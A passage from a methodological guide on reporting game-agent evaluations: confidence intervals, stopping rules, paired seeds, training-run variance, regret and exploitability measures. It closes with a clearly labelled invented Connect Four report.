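To estimate how common these problems are, researchers would have to choose benchmarks at random and check each one in the same way, for example by changing one stated setting at a time and seeing whether the results change. Even then, a sample of 30 benchmarks would give only a rough estimate. If six had a serious mismatch, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 10% to 37%. If none did, the true share could still be as high as about 10%.

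## What a trustworthy report should contain

A win rate is much more useful when readers know exactly which game the agent played, who its opponents were and how much of the result could be luck. Most of this can be reported in a few lines, but playing enough games and searching for the agent's weaknesses take more work.

### A match protocol worth copying

Rubin wanted to know whether a search agent could beat ByteRL, the *Legends of Code and Magic* champion, under competition conditions. Earlier tests suggested a narrow margin, so the match needed many games. Before it began, Rubin fixed the agent's settings, the number of games and a block of seeds that no other test had used. The competition's official referee ran the match and allowed 200 milliseconds for each move after the first. The players had identical decks and alternated who went first. Rubin also named the type of rented computer,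 because the agent can search more in 200 milliseconds on a faster machine.

The agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games, with a 95% interval from 50.37% to 52.33%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so the agent was probably slightly better than ByteRL under these conditions. With the same win rate over 1,000 games, the interval would have run from about 48.3% to 54.4%. That range includes 50%, so the result would not have shown which agent was better.

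The agent won 54% to 56% of its games when it went first and 46.6% when it went second, so the order of play alone could have reversed the result.

Rubin also acknowledges that the agent could not have entered the competition, because it used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory and the limit was 256 megabytes. A tester can improve on this protocol by posting the plan publicly with a date, so readers can check that it came before the games.

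### What to fix before the first game

The tester should publish the referee's code or state its exact version, along with the rules for draws, scoring and illegal moves. Readers can then find out which game the agent played if the written rules and the code disagree.

The report must give the complete starting state, including anything a picture of the board leaves out. In one test by PSDG, recording a single die as a 6 when it showed another number lowered the first player's win rate by about 21 percentage points.

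Seeds are most useful when a report lists them explicitly and includes the program that turns each one into a starting position. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, lists its main seeds by number and gives a formula for 100 others. For each headline figure, its data files also record a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches.

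The protocol should state the seats, time limits and hardware, as well as what the agent may recompute during a game and remember between games.

The report should give each opponent's name, version and settings, and the list should run from weak to strong. At least one opponent should be good enough to win a large share of its games. A name alone isn't enough. The "very difficult" *StarCraft* AI, for example, apparently gave its units no orders. A quick check is to change the opponent's settings, or remove it, and see whether the results change. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, also recommends that researchers describe how they tuned their programs and tune the baselines the same way. Otherwise an opponent may be weak only because nobody tried to improve it.

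The table matches each item with a failure from earlier sections that it would have revealed, or made easier to spot.

| Item | Failure it helps to catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and referee code, by version | *StarCraft* results from different versions of the game; the Go dispute over dead stones | Mistakes in the agent's own model of the rules |
| Full starting state | Dice positions that look the same but have different best moves | An agent that ignores part of the state |
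| Published seeds | Two sets of dice openings with unexplained differences | Weaknesses that appear only on other seeds |
| Seats, time limits and what the agent may recompute | A solver that lost more often with a frozen plan | Poor results under other conditions |
| Named opponents, weak to strong | A planner that lacked the move-100 rule | Weaknesses that none of these opponents exploits |
| Number of games, fixed in advance | A match that ended at a lucky moment | A version chosen because it did well against the same opponents |
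| Interval | Small gaps between agents that played only 30 games | Any error other than luck in the games |
| Regret, exploitability or a trained attacker's score | Strong Go and card-game agents with losing lines | Rules that the solver lacks; weaknesses that the attacker missed |

### The Wilson interval

The simplest 95% confidence interval for a win rate p over n games is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). It works badly near 0% and 100%, where results against weak baselines usually fall. For an agent that wins 30 games out of 30, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though the agent could still lose some future games.

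The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every true win rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 30 wins out of 30, the interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the centre isn't the measured rate. It lies slightly closer to 50%, which keeps the interval from shrinking to nothing or going past 100%. According to D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, the method works well with as few as three attempts.

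| Games | Interval if the agent wins 50% | Interval if the agent wins 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.4–59.6% | 94.6–99.8% |
| 1,000 | 46.9–53.1% | 98.2–99.5% |
| 10,000 | 49.0–51.0% | 98.8–99.2% |

When the win rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points at 1,000 games and 1 point at 10,000. A tester needs four times as many games to halve it.

The formula assumes that every game is a win or a loss. Aguilar Martín shows that it is still safe when a draw counts as half a win. Draws reduce the variance of a single game from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p) − ¼ × P(draw), so the interval can be too wide but not too narrow.

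The formula also assumes that the games are independent, and violating this assumption is more serious. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared the same prompt, game and history. When the researchers resampled whole groups of related trials, the resulting interval was typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson interval, as if the study had about one seventeenth as many trials. Games that repeat the same opening against the same opponent can cause the same problem.

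### Why the number of games must come first

If a tester checks the confidence interval after every few games and stops as soon as it favours the new agent, each check is another chance for luck to produce a false result. Li, Chen and Huang simulated this in *AV-AIVAT* (2026) on a leaderboard of equally strong agents. The tester wrongly declared a difference 61% of the time, even though each interval had a stated 95% confidence level.

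Fixing the number of games in advance solves the problem but can be wasteful. The poker program Libratus played all 120,000 scheduled hands against professionals over 20 days, regardless of how early its lead became decisive. Long matches are also expensive with language-model agents. Li and colleagues cite a cost of 7 to 30 cents per poker hand, or $700 to $3,000 for 10,000 hands.

They recommend a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. This lets the tester check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. By the approximate formula that Li and colleagues use, the interval is at least about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one after the same number of games, so a match needs more than twice as many games to reach the same precision. The method shortens testing when the difference between the agents is large and becomes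 clear early.

Developers of the chess engine Stockfish use a different stopping rule. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, they set two hypotheses about how much a change improves the engine, then play until the evidence clearly favours one. Either rule is sound if the tester chooses it in advance. Li and colleagues recommend publishing every result up to an early stop, the stopping rule and the settings of the interval, so that others can check the decision to stop.

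Testers can also reduce the effect of luck on each result. In poker, a method called AIVAT estimates how much each random event helped the agent and subtracts that amount. If the possible cards are worth 10 chips to the agent on average and the card it receives is worth 13, AIVAT takes 3 chips off its result. Because the tester knows the probability of every card, the corrections average to zero and don't favour either player. AIVAT also corrects for the agent's own random choices.

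AIVAT typically reduced the variance 54-fold across 15 language-model configurations and 71,439 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tenth of the usual number of hands was enough with AIVAT. The estimates of a card's value must not depend on the hand they correct, because a tester who adjusts them after seeing the results can produce a false difference.

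### The same luck for both agents

When a tester compares two agents, each can play the same opponent with the same deals. This design is called paired seeds. The tester subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each seed, then averages the differences. If each agent plays n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) ÷ n

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two agents' results, and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same seed. A good deal tends to help both agents, which makes ρ positive and the variance smaller. If the two spreads are equal, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of games by 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 doubles the effective number, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

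Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested pairing in a simulated economy where a learning program sets taxes. Sharma trained the program on the same 22 seeds with and without a universal basic income. The basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, and the paired interval for the change, −0.052 to −0.027, excluded zero. Ignoring the pairing widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

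Pairing makes no difference when the correlation is zero, and is worse than using separate seeds when the correlation is negative. The correlation can disappear if the program uses one random generator for everything, because the same random numbers may determine different events after the agents make different moves. Shuffling the whole deck before play, or giving the dice their own generator, avoids this.

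Chess testers use a related design, the game pair, in which two engines play the same opening twice, swapping colours, and the pair's total score counts as one result. If an opening favours White, the advantage cancels within the pair. Stockfish reports that this saves a substantial number of games, but the saving depends on the openings. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, gives the results of 4,186 games between two versions of an engine. The new version scored 52.0%, with a margin of error of 1.10 points if the games count separately and 1.09 if the pairs do, so pairing saved almost no games there.

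### Many games or many training runs

A tester can play a million games with one trained agent and still learn little about the method that produced it. A second training run, with a different seed, might give a much better or worse agent. If a tester trains m agents and plays n games with each, the variance of their average win rate is roughly

σ_train² ÷ m + p(1 − p) ÷ (m × n)

where σ_train is the standard deviation of true win rates between training runs. Suppose that it is 5 points and the agents win about half their games. With one agent and 10,000 games, the standard error is 5.0 points, nearly all of it from training. With ten agents and 1,000 games each, it falls to 1.7 points for the same total number of games.

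In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed how misleading a few runs can be. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with one algorithm, TRPO, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. The code also mattered, as three published versions of TRPO with the same network size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

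In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games. Researchers usually made three to ten runs, but a reliable median score on this benchmark required 50 to 100. When fewer runs are possible, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval around the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

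Some researchers have reported an algorithm's best score during training, while others have reported its score at the end. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat another called DER when the two were scored in these different ways, but DER scored far higher than CURL when both were scored CURL's way. A report should therefore state how the researchers chose the version they tested, and include results from retesting that version on new games.

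The number of seeds varies between papers. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that the margin of error averaged 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Its main results use ten. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every variant of its method on the same 50 seeds and reports the paired differences.

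Few researchers can afford enough runs to confirm a small gain. The number needed for each of two methods is about

16 × σ_train² ÷ Δ²

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points in its own training runs. At that level, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs about 99. It adds that "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds".

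The right test design depends on the claim. Rubin claimed that one particular agent beat ByteRL, and many games with that agent are enough to test this. Kelidari and colleagues likewise say that the 2.1-point margin around their final agent's win rate covers only luck in its games, not differences between training runs. For a claim about a training method, the seed is the proper unit of analysis, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains. Extra tests of the same trained policy don't count as extra training runs.

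### Regret against an exact solver

If a solver can value every position, the tester can grade each move instead of waiting for the result. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, an agent that turns a won position into a draw has a regret of ½ on that move, even if its opponent blunders later and the agent wins.

In a game without luck after the start, these errors explain the result exactly:

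result = starting value − agent's total regret + opponent's total regret

The starting value is what the agent would score with best play on both sides. In PSDG's test against a random player, the average starting value was 0.914 and the solver's win rate was 0.998. If the solver made no mistakes, the random player's mistakes account for the whole difference of 0.084 per game. In games with dice or cards, the formula needs another term for luck, which averages to zero.

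PSDG proposes five measures:

- The legal-move rate is the share of attempted moves that the rules allow. It separates trouble with the rules or the move format from poor judgement.
- The optimal-move rate is the share of moves with zero regret. It treats small and large errors alike.
- Regret per move measures how much the errors cost.
- The outcome on a fixed set of seeds gives an ordinary win rate that others can reproduce.
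- Results split by protocol show how the score changes when, for example, the agent may recompute its plan.

Several moves may be equally good, so the tester should count every move with zero regret as optimal, even if the solver would have chosen a different one. PSDG defines regret only under its own rules and protocol. The same move could be right when both players exchange dice at once and wrong when one player sees the other's choice first, so an average over both protocols would be hard to interpret. PSDG's summary advises researchers to "report metrics at the same pin", meaning under the same fixed conditions.

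### Substitutes when no solver exists

Most popular games are too large to solve. Kelidari and colleagues suggest three substitutes: the strongest rule-based player available, a frozen pool of rated agents, or a saved version of the agent itself. The tester should freeze the substitute before tuning begins, so that the standard doesn't change as the agent does. A shared opponent also makes results from different teams comparable. Provost and colleagues offer one for two-player poker, a program that beat the former competition champion Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands.

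Researchers can also test the same grading method on a smaller game whose solution can be computed. Kelidari and colleagues did this in Leduc poker, where a simple learning agent lost an average of 0.085 chips per hand to a near-optimal player and a random player lost about 0.78. This checks the method, but it doesn't show how close their gin rummy agents are to perfect play.

A trained attacker's score is the closest substitute for exploitability, but it means little unless readers know how much effort went into the attack. The report should state the learning method, how much training the attacker had, how many attacks the researchers tried, and what the attacker could see and do. Rubin's attackers trained for 250 rounds of PPO on a fixed set of 32 decks, with one attack per defender. Rubin reports the average of the last five tests and the best single test. The average is safer to use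 unless the tester replays the best attacker on new seeds.

### Objections to fixing and publishing everything

Publishing seeds makes overfitting easier, since a developer can tune an agent to do well on exactly those games. D'Oro and colleagues show an extreme case with agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. They recorded a language model's successful actions on each task, then replayed them with a one-megabyte script that took no input from the screen. On two benchmarks that always start the same way, the script scored 71.1% and 41.5%, while the model scored 70.6% and 32.7%. On a third benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. A game agent that always plays the same deterministic opponent from the same start could also win by replaying moves.

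The tester can guard against this by holding some seeds back. Publishing a hash of the secret list in advance lets readers confirm later that nobody changed it. A much lower win rate on the secret seeds suggests overfitting. But until the tester releases the list, others have to take those results on trust.

Testing under a single set of rules can also hide how badly an agent copes with slightly different ones. A Go program might do well under one scoring rule and pass too early under another. Testers should therefore choose a few variants in advance, fix the rules of each as carefully as those of the main game, and report the results separately. The report should also say whether the agent was told about the change, since an agent that wasn't told may do badly even if it could have adapted. D'Oro and colleagues add that testers should check every variant automatically, because some combinations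 of settings may be impossible to win or already won at the start.

A third difficulty is that trained attackers take a lot of compute and give only a lower bound on exploitability. Small teams may not have enough compute, and can reasonably leave the attacker out if they claim only that the agent beats the opponents listed. To claim that the agent plays soundly, a team needs to try at least an attack that takes little compute and, if it fails, try the same attack on a comparable agent.

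Regret can also mislead, because it is correct only if the solver has the true rules. A solver without the move-100 rule would assign no regret to mistakes an agent made because it left out the same rule. As a partial check, the starting value of every finished game, minus the agent's regret, plus the opponent's regret, must equal the referee's result. If it doesn't, the solver and the referee use different rules, or one of them has a bug. This check takes almost no extra work, but it can find a missing rule only if a game reaches a point where the rule changes the result. The sample should therefore include games between strong players.

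### An invented report in two versions

The agent, opponents and results in this example are invented. The bare version of the report is one sentence: "Our agent wins 99% of its games at Connect Four."

The complete version starts with the conditions.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Rules | Seven columns, six rows; a full grid is a draw; an illegal move loses; referee version 2.1, with code |
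| Starting states | 5,000 different positions after six random moves, listed with the player to move |
| Held-back states | 500 more positions, secret until next year; hash published now |
| Protocol | Each position played twice with sides swapped; one second per move on a named processor; the agent recomputes every move and remembers nothing between games |
| Number of games | 10,000 per opponent, fixed in a dated public plan |
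| Training | Ten agents from ten training seeds; they averaged 36% against the search program, with a range of 29% to 43% |
| Agent tested | The agent from the first training seed, chosen before any tests |
| Moves | All legal; 96% had zero regret |
| Variant | A full grid counts as a win for the second player; the agent knew this and won 33% against the search program |

The report then gives the results against each opponent. It states regret as the average total per game, calculated with an exact solver whose values matched the referee's result in every game.

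| Opponent | Agent's win rate (%) | 95% interval (%) | Agent's regret | Opponent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.0 | 98.8–99.2 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Script that wins or blocks when it can, and otherwise plays at random | 81.0 | 80.2–81.8 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Search program, 1,000 simulations per move | 38.0 | 37.1–39.0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Exact solver | 19.0 | 18.2–19.8 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

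The last entry describes an attacker, the best of three attempts, that trained for 20 million games against the frozen agent. It won 86.0% of 1,000 new games from the held-back positions, with an interval from 83.7% to 88.0%. Even at the bottom of that interval, the agent's exploitability is at least about 0.34.

Both versions contain the same 99%, but only the complete one lets a reader work out where it came from. Each position is played from both sides, so the average starting value is 0.5. The agent's mistakes lowered this by 0.21 wins per game, and the random player's mistakes raised it by 0.70, more than three times as much, which gives 0.5 − 0.21 + 0.70 = 0.99.
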